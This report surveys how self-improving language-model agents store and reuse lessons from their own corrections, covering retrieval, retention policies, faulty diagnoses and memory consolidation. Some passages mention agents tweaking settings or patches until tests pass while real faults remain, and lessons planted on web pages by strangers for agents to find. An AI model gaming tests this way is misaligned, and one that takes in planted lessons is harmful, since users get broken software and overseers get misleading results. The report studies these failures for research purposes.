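# Deciding what a self-improving agent should remember from its own corrections

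## What an agent stores after correcting itself

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as fixing a bug or finding an old order in an online shop. The model itself only turns text into text. A surrounding layer of software, which *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, runs the commands the model writes, passes the results back, and keeps whatever must last from one step to the next.

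A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. An agent can therefore spend an hour correcting a mistake and start the next session with no record of the correction. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* that agents often recover from a mistake within a session but are just as likely to repeat it in a new one.

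The usual remedy is to have the agent write notes on what it learned after a correction. On later tasks, the harness adds some of those notes to the model's context. In this report, a lesson is any item that an agent stores from a past attempt to use later, and the memory store is the whole collection. Some notes will be wrong, some will become outdated, and some may come from a person with bad intentions. The model will still read them, so somebody or something has to decide which ones to keep.

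### From a failed test to a stored lesson

Suppose a coding agent is testing a program that handles dates, and a date test fails. The agent reads the error, suspects the time zone, and sets it to UTC, the reference time from which other time zones are offset. It reruns the test, which passes, and then stores one sentence: "if a date test fails, set the time zone to UTC".

The last step of the loop comes some weeks later, when a date test fails in another project. The harness searches the store, finds the sentence, and pastes it into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work. The agent then behaves differently because the prompt has changed, even though the weights are the same.

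The transcript is the raw record of an attempt, with its actions, observations and outcome. The evaluator is whatever judges the attempt. Here it is a test suite, but it could be a person or another model.

A passing test shows that the repair worked, but not that the agent has improved. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for coding agents. The memory must remain useful after the harness clears the session's context, and it must transfer to new tasks, with a check that it applies to them. The time-zone lesson has met neither requirement when the agent stores it.

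An agent can store corrections in weights as well as in text. Kansal and colleagues train an adapter, a small add-on to the weights, for each failure and leave the original weights frozen. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for assistants, reflections stored in adapters gave a success rate 10.3 points higher than reflections in the prompt. The harness still has to select the right adapter, though. When it loaded one that did not match the task, the agent did worse than with no adapter.

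### Why the agent reads only a few lessons at a time

A model can't simply be shown everything, because it can take in only so much text at once (its context window) and full records fill that space quickly. The failed transcripts and reflections that Kansal and colleagues collected on GAIA came to more than ten times the window of the model they used. Designers often set a limit much smaller than the window. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a long-running agent that gets about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) by default for its identity, current status and retrieved cases combined.

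So the harness picks a handful, usually by similarity search. A separate model, the embedding model, turns each stored task description into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new task *q* arrives, the harness computes its vector too and compares it with the vector of every stored task *d*:

similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

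This score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness ranks the stored tasks by this score and takes the top *k*, along with their lessons.

The formula measures how similar two task descriptions are, not whether a lesson is correct. "A date test fails in the billing module" is similar to "a date test fails in the calendar module" even if the two failures have different causes.

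The number of records retrieved per task, *k*, tends to be small. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents, which retrieve one, three and four past records. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrieves one past experience by default. On 187 online-shopping tasks, its agent succeeded 39.0% of the time without memory, 49.7% with one retrieved experience, and 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with two, three and four. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra experiences introduce conflicts and noise. The drop from one experience to four is ten tasks, on one model, so the exact size of the decline deserves little weight. Still, every setting with memory beat the one without it, and retrieving more than one experience did not improve the result.

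The prompt has room for only a few lessons. A poor lesson that ranks first can make the agent perform worse and also keep out a better one.

### Case-based reasoning, an older form of the loop

Researchers built systems around this loop long before language models existed. Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence, dating from the 1980s, in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. A case is a stored problem with its solution and, often, its outcome. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers one seen two weeks earlier with the same important symptoms, and starts from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They divided the process into four steps, which became the standard division and apply to language-model agents with little change. *Review of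 Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) still uses them.

| Step | In case-based reasoning | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the stored case most like the new problem | The harness runs a similarity search and puts the top lessons into the prompt |
| Reuse | Copy the old solution or adapt it | The model plans and acts with the lessons in view |
| Revise | Test the proposed solution and repair it if it fails | The evaluator judges the attempt; the model diagnoses the fault and tries again |
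| Retain | Choose what to keep, in what form, and how to index it | The model writes a lesson; a rule decides whether it enters the store |

CHEF, an early system that devised cooking recipes, shows how much the revise step could involve. When a recipe failed in its internal simulation, CHEF used causal knowledge to explain the failure, changed the recipe to remove the cause, and recorded the general situation that had led to the problem so that it could foresee it next time. Aamodt and Plaza also point out that evaluation can be slow. A medical treatment may take months to show its effect, and they allow the case to be stored in the meantime as long as it is marked as not yet evaluated.

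Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, write the correspondence down as mathematics. Let *s* be the agent's current situation, *M* its store of cases, *c* one case and *a* an action. The probability that the agent takes action *a* is then

π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σ μ(*c* | *s*, *M*) · p(*a* | *s*, *c*), summed over all cases *c* in *M*.

The term μ is the chance that the agent retrieves case *c*, and p is the chance that the language model outputs *a* after reading it. Since the model's weights stay frozen, p is a fixed function, and only the way the agent chooses from the store and the store's contents can change with experience. Zhou and colleagues focus mostly on retrieval and train a rule that learns which cases lead to reward. Their formal definition of the store simply adds each new case with the reward it earned, though they criticize most agent systems for continually adding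 cases without selecting among them.

Older systems that adapted solutions needed domain-specific rules for turning an old answer into a new one, but a language model can do much of that from general knowledge. This knowledge helps less with the retain step, because the value of a lesson depends on tasks that haven't arrived yet.

### Lessons in the agent's own words

Agents have stored written lessons from their own mistakes since 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a short reflection after each failed attempt, then reads it and at most a few earlier ones before trying the same task again. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carries lessons from one task to others. Its model compares failed and successful transcripts and maintains a list of general insights by adding, editing and voting on them.

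ReasoningBank, a more recent design, has a model judge from the transcript whether each attempt succeeded, without access to the right answer. The same model then writes up to three lessons, with separate instructions for successes (explain why the attempt worked) and failures (explain what went wrong and what would prevent it). Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The harness stores the lessons under the original task and retrieves them by similarity search when a new task resembles it.

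In one shopping task, a user wanted the date of their first purchase. Without memory, the agent opened the table of recent orders and reported the latest purchase. With a stored hint to explore the full purchase history, it found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues gave three models a store of lessons from earlier attempts and tested them on 684 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. Success rates rose from 40.5% to 48.8%, from 46.7% to 53.9%, and from 41.7% to 46.3%. On 500 software bugs, two of the models gained 4.6 and 3.4 percentage points. Lessons from failures contributed to the improvement. On the shopping tasks, the success rate was 49.7% when the store included them and 46.5% when it was built from successes alone. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones may need such lessons less often, so the gain could well be different now.

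The judging model agreed with the true outcome on only 72.7% of the shopping tasks, so more than a quarter of those transcripts went to the lesson-writing step with the wrong label. The agent also adds every new lesson to its store and never removes any, a design Ouyang and colleagues chose to isolate the effect of the lessons' content.

### What a retention policy decides

A retention policy determines what an agent stores and what happens to it afterwards. One old policy is to add everything. Wilson and Leake (2001) found in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* that most case-based systems added each new case without examining the cases already stored. A fuller policy covers four kinds of decision.

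- Add. The policy lets a new lesson into the store or turns it away.
- Rewrite. It corrects a lesson, narrows it, or makes it more general. Merging several lessons into one also belongs here.
- Delete. It removes a lesson for good. In ExpeL each insight starts with a count of two, which votes and edits move up or down, and the insight disappears when the count reaches zero. A cruder rule goes by age: *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) uses a version of Reflexion that holds three reflections and drops the oldest when a fourth arrives.
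- Withdraw. It stops the agent from retrieving a lesson but keeps the record.

Withdrawing a lesson, which means taking it out of use but keeping it on record, is easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues describe a memory system, Mem0, with operations to add, update, delete or do nothing, but none to withdraw. A deleted lesson can still affect later work, and anyone investigating why the agent behaved oddly last month will want to read it. Brady's system allows this because its logs are append-only. Replaying them produces the agent's current memory, and an operator can trace any case to the event that created it.

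The agent can judge its own lessons, as it does when it votes on insights in ExpeL, or the harness can give that job to another model, a test or a person. Xiong and colleagues compared several of these options for deciding what to add to memory. Their agents answered questions about hospital records, predicted a car's path, and identified attacks on a network. Each began with a small set of past records. One version never added to it, one added everything, one added what a language model approved, and one added only what passed a strict check against the known right answer, which stood in for a careful human reviewer.

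| Rule for adding | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Add what the strict check approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. Adding everything did worse than adding nothing in all three cases, though only slightly on network attacks. On driving, the agent also did worse when a language model chose what to store than when it stored nothing new. These results may not carry over to other agents. The stores held past tasks with the agent's full output, whereas ReasoningBank would hold short written lessons, and few working agents have the right answer to check against.

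Tests are the obvious substitute in programming, where they are easy to run and their results are hard to dispute. In the time-zone example, though, the test checked the repaired program, but nothing checked the sentence that the agent wrote afterwards.

### Eight questions about one lesson

The rule "If a date test fails, set the time zone to UTC" sounds sensible and comes from a repair that worked. An agent following most of the policies above would store it. Whether it should depends on several questions.

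- Is it true? The test passed after the change, which doesn't establish that the time zone was the fault, let alone that it is the fault whenever a date test fails.
- In what form should the agent keep it? It could store the transcript, the single sentence, or a broader rule drawn from several date problems.
- Is it worth its cost? A capable model might think of UTC unprompted, in which case the lesson takes up room and changes nothing.
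- Does another lesson cover it? The store may already hold advice to run all tests with a fixed clock and time zone.
- Does it mislead? A date test can fail over a leap year, and similarity search will bring up the UTC lesson anyway.
- Is it still valid? The project may since have switched to local time on purpose.
- Is it safe? An agent that learns to change settings until a test passes may hide a real fault, and customers could get the wrong appointment times.
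- Who put it there? The agent may have worked it out, or copied it from a web page that a stranger wrote for agents to find.

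## Whether a lesson drawn from a repair is correct

After its date test passes, the agent in the time-zone example can form three beliefs. The first, the repair, is that setting the time zone to UTC made the test pass. The second, the diagnosis, is that a wrong time zone caused the failure. The third, which the agent stored, is the rule that setting UTC will fix failing date tests in general.

### Repair, diagnosis and rule

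A repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a program has a bug that drops the UTC offset whenever it saves a time, and a test fails because the test machine runs on New York time. The agent switches the machine to UTC, and the test passes because the missing offset is now zero. The agent concludes that the machine had the wrong setting, but the bug is still in the program, and a customer in New York later runs into it.

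A correct diagnosis can still lead to a false rule. Suppose a date test fails because the machine has the wrong setting, and the agent concludes that it should change that setting whenever a date test fails. Other date tests fail for other reasons, such as mishandled leap years, and an agent that follows the rule in those cases will change a correct setting and leave the fault unfixed.

Even confirming the repair takes more than one passing test, because an agent that retries sometimes succeeds by luck. Kansal and colleagues gave their agents three more encounters with each of 185 tasks the agents had failed. When an agent fixed a task at the first encounter by plain retrying, it solved that task at both later encounters only 42.9% of the time. With adapters trained on the agent's mistakes, the figure was 67.3%.

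An agent can check a diagnosis by changing only the suspected cause and seeing whether the outcome changes. To check a rule, it has to try the rule on tasks other than those the rule came from.

### How often the diagnosis is wrong

In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define the decisive error in a failed attempt as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the attempt succeed. They tested three recent models on Who&When, a set of 184 failed attempts with the decisive step marked. When given a whole transcript, the models named the exact step 15% to 18% of the time and came within three steps of it 61% to 73% of the time.

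DeFA maps which later steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows errors along those links. It reached 52.7% with its best model, but only 17.2% on transcripts of 33 steps or more. On a second benchmark, which uses injected errors, simply asking the models already gave about 70%. The error rate depends a lot on the kind of failure.

Better diagnoses produced better lessons. Deng and colleagues used their diagnostic method in Trace2Skill, a system that revises a written guide after studying an agent's transcripts. The system revised its guide on 100 spreadsheet tasks, and the agent then attempted 100 new ones. Across four combinations of model and starting guide, accuracy on the new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own diagnoses. The experiment covered only spreadsheet tasks.

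A wrong diagnosis can do further damage once the agent stores it and reads it before the next attempt. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, looked for this in published logs of Reflexion running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent had up to 15 trials in each of 134 environments from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household where a task might be to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. In 50 environments it needed at least one reflection. To find the ones where it had stopped learning, they computed a repetition rate:

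repetition rate = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

They called an environment frozen if the rate was 0.5 or more, and 16 of the 50 were. The agent needed 7.6 trials on average in the frozen environments and 1.5 in the others. None of the 121 reflections from the frozen environments named the object the task was about. In the mug task, the agent wrote 14 reflections in a row about a tomato and a microwave, although the environment restated the correct task at the start of every trial.

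Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. Their measure is crude. It counts a reflection as confabulated if it leaves out the target object, but a sensible note about where to search might leave that out too. To see whether the memory caused the failures, they reran the 16 environments and wiped the memory before each trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial, after previously needing seven and eight trials. It did not solve the other 14 within ten trials.

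Those two cases are good evidence that stored reflections can hurt. The other 14 are harder to interpret. Dixit and colleagues state that the original agent solved none of the 16 within ten trials, but their table lists trial counts of ten or fewer for 12 of them. The rerun may therefore have differed from the original in more than its memory.

They also tried to improve the reflections by using a small program to scan each transcript for repeated actions and actions that had no effect. The model then had to explain those failures. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from zero to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, but the agent still solved only 3 of the 16 environments. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections without this help, but solved only two environments.

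More specific feedback may help with diagnosis. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the agent could see which unit test failed, and its reflections stopped changing on 4 of 23 problems (17%). The rate was 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in WebShop, a simulated online store, where the agent learned only that it had failed. These domains differ in many other ways, so the feedback may not explain the whole gap.

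### Learning from failure alone

An agent could misdiagnose many failures and still pick up enough good rules to improve. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested whether that happens (this is a different Zhao from the lead author of ExpeL). Their agent starts with an empty store and works through a sequence of tasks. Let *S*(*t*) be the store after task *t*, *τ*(*t*) the transcript of that attempt, and *U* the procedure that updates the store. Then

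*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t* − 1) if the attempt succeeded,

*S*(*t*) = *U*(*S*(*t* − 1), *τ*(*t*)) if it failed.

The experimenters' software identifies the failed attempts and passes on only their transcripts. Neither the agent nor the updater receives the verdict, a score or a correct answer, and neither is told that every transcript comes from a failed attempt.

Zhao and colleagues ran ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness under these conditions. SkillOpt edits a guide and accepts an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness sorts its lessons into general strategies and procedures for particular topics. The ten models ranged from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Sol, though not every model ran in every framework. The four environments were ALFWorld, WebShop, a checked version of WebArena, and τ²-Bench-Verified, in which the agent handles customer service for an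 airline, a retailer and a phone company.

Each model learned from tasks it had already failed three times. The experimenters then measured how often the agent solved a failed task when it retried with the newly updated store (source-task recovery) and how well it did on a fixed set of tasks that it never learned from (the held-out score).

Zhao and colleagues found that agents recovered some failed tasks but improved little on held-out ones. On the WebArena sites, agents recovered 3.5% to 15.4% of the failed tasks, and most finished at or below their initial held-out score. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its failed tasks on the Reddit site, while its held-out score there fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. In WebShop, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt, which rose from 21.6 to 32.2 in WebShop. A longer run of 800 household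 tasks with three of the models didn't produce sustained gains either.

Individual figures here are noisy. The held-out set for Reddit has 27 tasks, so the drop from 55.6% to 48.1% is a difference of two tasks. Some of the recoveries may also be luck. An agent that can solve a task one time in ten has about a two-in-three chance of failing it four times in a row, and may then pass the fifth attempt with no help from its lessons. The evidence for the overall finding is that the same pattern appears across so many models and environments.

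### Four kinds of faulty lesson

To find out what was going wrong, three annotators compared transcripts with the reflections and lessons drawn from them, looking for four faults.

- False success. The lesson praises something that contributed to the failure. An agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp and had 30 steps. It spent 20 of them on ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, walked away from it to look for the lamp and ran out of steps. Its lesson recommended exhaustive search.
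- Misattribution. The lesson misses the cause or invents one. An agent looking for the page "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers". Its lesson was to confirm the current page from the filters and navigation trail, which it had already done. The actual mistake was to accept a page with a different name as the closest match, and the lesson doesn't warn against that.
- Distortion. The diagnosis is right, but the lesson loses a condition. In WebShop, an agent must go back from a results page before it can start a new search. The stored version told it always to go back from a results page, which would rule out opening a product.
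- Harmful guidance. An unsupported judgment becomes an instruction that leads to new failures. After one failed call, a phone-support agent stored a rule to hand the customer to a human after three unsuccessful explanations. On a later call, the customer asked for step-by-step help and the agent transferred them, with six of the required actions not done.

The table gives the share of reviewed updates with each fault. One update can have several faults, so the figures don't add up to a total. The last two columns compare two models, both using Evo-Harness, on household tasks.

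| Fault | Range over all settings | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 19.7–43.8% | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Misattribution | 24.6–53.2% | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Distortion | 19.5–35.1% | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| Harmful guidance | 23.0–43.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons between these two models, so stronger models probably write better lessons. The setting must also account for some of the false successes, because an agent that doesn't know it failed can easily praise what it did. In the phone-support example, Zhao and colleagues found two calls on which the agent cited the rule and then failed, but they didn't rerun those calls without the rule.

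False success and misattribution are errors of diagnosis, but a correct diagnosis can also become a false rule, as in the WebShop distortion.

### When the lessons are correct

To test whether bad lessons were the whole problem, Zhao and colleagues compared using the full store of lessons, only the lessons that people had verified by hand, and no lessons. They ran this comparison in five configurations, two with Qwen3.5-27B using ReasoningBank and three with GPT-5.6 Sol using Evo-Harness.

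Verification modestly improved recovery of the original tasks in all five. On held-out tasks, the final score with verified lessons was no higher than with no lessons in four of the five. Zhao and colleagues found that the verified lessons were tied to the particular steps and conditions of the task they came from, so an accurate lesson from one shopping task can be useless on the next.

They then gave Qwen3.5-27B the things that the original setup had withheld.

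- Verifier feedback. The updater saw the official verdict, and in some environments the expected actions too. Held-out scores generally improved on learning from failures blind, but the gains were limited.
- Extra interaction. While reflecting, the agent could go back into the environment for 5, 10 or 20 more turns to investigate. This helped somewhat, and the larger budgets added little.
- Successful attempts. Learning only from successes gave the largest gains on held-out tasks. A mix of successes and failures came in below that.

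Zhao and colleagues infer that an agent learns what went wrong from a failure and a whole working procedure from a success. That is plausible, but the successes and failures they compared also differed in task difficulty. The successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from easier tasks may suit an ordinary held-out set better.

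Other experiments have found that agents can learn a good deal from failures. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps. The agent wrote lessons from 244 tasks and then attempted 76 new ones with different contacts, files and calendars. It succeeded 48.3% of the time without lessons, 49.9% with lessons from successes, and 58.9% with lessons from failures. The advantage of lessons from failures came from search tasks. On tasks that required a series of actions, lessons from successes did slightly better (52.1% against 50.0%).

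Kansal and colleagues, who store lessons in adapters, also found that lessons from failures can transfer to other tasks. Training adapters on 28 easy GAIA tasks that the agent had failed raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% for a plain second try.

These agents worked under easier conditions than those of Zhao and colleagues. They were told when they had failed, and they learned from ordinary failures, not only from tasks they had failed three times. When Allard and colleagues hid the outcomes, the agent judged its own success correctly 70% of the time, and its score with lessons from both successes and failures fell from 56.1% to 51.2%.

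The content of the lessons may also matter. One Gaia2 lesson was to look up a person's address in the contacts app before emailing them. That holds for every task on that phone, whoever the contacts are.

### What carries over between coding tasks

Results for coding agents are similar. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six coding benchmarks, from short puzzles to machine-learning research. For each task, the agent read three memories, all drawn from the other benchmarks. When the memories were short general lessons, the average share of tasks GPT-5-mini solved at least once in three tries rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, and the share it solved on a single try rose from 43.5% to 45.4%. Two other models gained 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points over three tries.

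Kim and colleagues collected the tasks that the agent solved only with the lessons and had GPT-5 classify why the lessons helped. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing, making small changes, writing a quick test and following the required output format. Algorithms and problem-solving strategies accounted for 5.5%. In one case, an agent fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, used a lesson from programming puzzles about writing small tests to check a fix. It fixed the bug, which the agent without lessons had failed to do.

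They also asked a model to guess each lesson's source task from its text. The lessons hardest to trace did better than the easiest, at 53.4% against 52.3% on three benchmarks. The difference is small, but it fits with what Zhao and colleagues saw in their verified lessons.

Agents can also misapply sound lessons. One stored lesson was to check that the necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. An agent that had to train five models took this as a reason to replace the full training with a short trial run, and failed the task. In other cases, lessons about testing led agents to trust their own superficial checks and miss the actual requirements.

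### Would storing only verified lessons be enough?

A natural response to these bad lessons is to store only verified lessons and expect the resulting memory to help the agent. That expectation depends on three premises.

- Somebody can tell correct lessons from incorrect ones before they enter the store.
- A correct lesson applies to later tasks that look similar to its source.
- An agent that reads a lesson that applies does better than it would have done without it.

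The first premise is doubtful in practice, because models often misjudge their own attempts. But when Zhao and colleagues had people check the lessons, held-out scores still didn't rise in four of five configurations. Their agents did somewhat better on the original tasks with verified lessons, which suggests that they could use a lesson when it fitted. So the second premise fails, because a lesson can be correct about its source and still not help with a new task, even one that looks similar.

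The premise about reading lessons is better supported, although the botched training run is an exception. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested written guides on 87 tasks. Guides curated by people raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while guides that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Written advice can evidently help a lot if its content is right.

One could defend the middle premise by defining a correct lesson as one that holds on new tasks. But then no one can verify a lesson by studying the transcript it came from, so the first premise becomes the problem instead.

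Systems sold as learning from verified experience mostly verify something narrower than whether a lesson is correct. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Zep AI that writes procedures only from attempts with a verified outcome and ties each claim to a recorded event. Procedures written from a strong model's attempts raised the success of three weaker models by 4.5 to 18.8 points on the same tasks, but the main benchmarks didn't test transfer to new ones. The service also doesn't run a procedure before accepting it.

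SkillOpt comes closer to checking the rule itself, because it tries each edit on separate tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, its held-out scores varied less than those of the other two frameworks, though the gains were still limited. A similar check for the time-zone lesson would try it on several other failing date tests. If one of them had a leap-year bug, that would show the rule is too broad.

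## Transcripts, lessons and merged rules

If that check turns up a leap-year bug, the agent has to narrow its time-zone rule, which requires knowing what was special about the original failure. The transcript of the repair includes the error message and the machine's old setting, but the one-sentence lesson omits both, so an agent that kept only the lesson has to guess.

### What each step of abstraction removes

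An agent can keep an experience as a raw transcript, a lesson that a model writes from that one attempt, or a rule that a model merges from many attempts. Consolidation means rewriting several transcripts or lessons into a shorter, more general text.

| Form | In the time-zone example | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The full log of the failed test, the change to UTC and the rerun | Everything the agent did and saw is there | None, but the log is long and mostly irrelevant to other tasks |
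| Written lesson | "If a date test fails, set the time zone to UTC" | Short enough to read before every task | The error message and the machine's old setting |
| Merged rule | "Run tests with a fixed clock, time zone and language", from several failures | Covers failures the agent hasn't met yet | Which failures the rule came from, and where it doesn't apply |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends that a summary drop incidental names and actions but keep the assumptions under which the lesson holds. The time-zone sentence drops the assumptions too. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and transfer. In its experiments on science questions, models did best on average with all three levels of memory: single experiences, insights about one problem, and patterns across problems.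 Those models trained on the memories, so an agent that only reads them in its prompt may not benefit in the same way.

### Retrying the same bug

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the step of turning a transcript into a written lesson. They had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 75 real bugs from 12 Python projects six times each, which produced 181 failures. They then reset the code and retried every failure five times, each time with a different memory in the prompt.

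- Nothing. The agent sees the original task again.
- The transcript, with long messages cut short.
- A lesson that the same model wrote from the same shortened transcript.
- A digest that a program extracted: the failing tests, the error lines and the files the attempt had changed.
- The lesson and the digest together.

| Memory in the prompt | Fixed the bug | Fixes that failed other tests | Fixed the bug and failed no other test |
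|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Digest | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and digest | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Memory raised the share of fixed bugs by 5.5 to 9.9 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The lesson did 1.7 points worse than the transcript it summarized, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better. With the larger GPT-5.4, which failed 85 times, the lesson did 3.5 points worse. So there is no sign that summarizing helped, and it required an extra model call.

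These numbers vary a lot. After the first 46 bugs, the transcript seemed to add 18.6 points, but on the remaining 29 it did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry. Most of the variation came from the failures themselves. Of the 181, 63 stayed unfixed under all five conditions and 17 were fixed under every one.

Memory did change how the agent behaved. The agent ended 30.9% of plain retries without editing any source file, compared with 13.8% of retries with the transcript. Every memory began with a notice that the last attempt had failed, and that notice alone might have made the agent try harder. Ye and colleagues therefore ran new retries with only the notice. On 156 of its failures, the smaller model fixed 28% with nothing added, 31% with the notice, 37% with the lesson and 43% with the transcript. The 12-point gap between transcript and notice was the only significant result among twelve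 planned comparisons. For GPT-5.4, the four figures were 48%, 41%, 47% and 58%. Knowing what went wrong probably helps the agent more than just knowing that the attempt failed, at least when it gets the whole transcript.

The last two columns of the table complicate this. A retry counted as a fix if it passed the tests that reveal the bug. When the experimenters later ran each project's full test suite, more of the fixes made with a transcript or digest failed tests that the official fix passes. On this stricter count, the lesson did slightly better than the transcript. One possible explanation is that an agent that has seen exactly how its last patch failed may write the next one to satisfy those particular tests. But the counts are small, and many of the failures in one project were code formatting checks.

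All of this concerns retries of the same bug, where the agent needs the file names and error messages in a transcript. On a new bug, most of them would be useless, and a short lesson might help more.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested memories on new tasks, using three models in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Agents that retrieved past transcripts beat agents that retrieved stored rules and summaries in seven of the nine combinations of model and environment. The largest gap was in WebShop, 50.7% against 38.3%. In the other two combinations, the difference was about one point or less. Storing both kinds of memory did worse than storing transcripts alone in seven combinations. The new tasks came from the same environments as the old ones, which favors transcripts, because a past search in the same shop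 is a good example of how to search it.

### What happens when a model keeps merging

Merging single lessons into rules seems to be the riskier step. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied it with puzzles in which a model sees pairs of colored grids and writes a program that turns each input grid into its output. The puzzles belong to six families, such as "change only the largest object". The model maintaining the memory received correct solutions, so bad transcripts couldn't explain a bad memory.

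They compared two schedules. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads the whole pool of solved puzzles and writes its memory in a single update. In streamed consolidation, it updates the memory after each puzzle or small batch, as an agent would while working.

The first test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. After ten rounds of streamed updates on the same puzzles, it solved 10. With a one-pass memory, it solved 18. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share GPT-5.4 failed after the streamed updates, but in the results it is the share solved.) Over ten repeats, it solved an average of 55.8% with streaming and 70.0% with one pass. Part of the fall from 100% is probably a selection effect, since a model that solves a puzzle once won't always solve it again.

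A larger test deals with that problem. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory over ten runs, 55.1% after one epoch of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Without memory, it solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten runs, but with memory it solved only 22 after the first epoch and 20 after the tenth. The experimenters had chosen puzzles that the model solved at least half the time. It would fail such a puzzle ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so chance can't explain why it no longer solved 13 of them after the tenth epoch.

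Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable step-by-step routines from transcripts. In WebShop, the agent's success rate was 64% with routines from 8 examples, but only 20% with routines from 128, the same as with no memory. One routine encouraged the agent to keep clicking through to the next page of results when it should have bought something, and removing that routine raised the success rate.

In a longer run in ALFWorld, the text itself got worse. GPT-5.4 wrote ten good entries, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote the memory 200 times as new examples came in. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original entries and 22 with the final ones, compared with 19 without memory. An early version of the memory included the fact that an agent can cool an object by holding it at the fridge, without putting it inside. By the end, two of the 38 entries were identical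 and 22 mentioned the desk lamp. Several included an instruction to always light the target, although only one of the six kinds of task involves a lamp.

A weak model did that rewriting, so Zhang and colleagues also let four stronger models manage their own memory. These models ran in a general-purpose coding agent with the largest reasoning budget available and could inspect, revise or delete anything they had stored. The table shows their success on 50 puzzles.

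| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. Measuring the decline from the best of several noisy scores exaggerates it, and GPT-5.5's drop was only six puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory, but two of the four finished below theirs.

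The length of the memory doesn't seem to be the cause. When the experimenters padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

### Three kinds of damage

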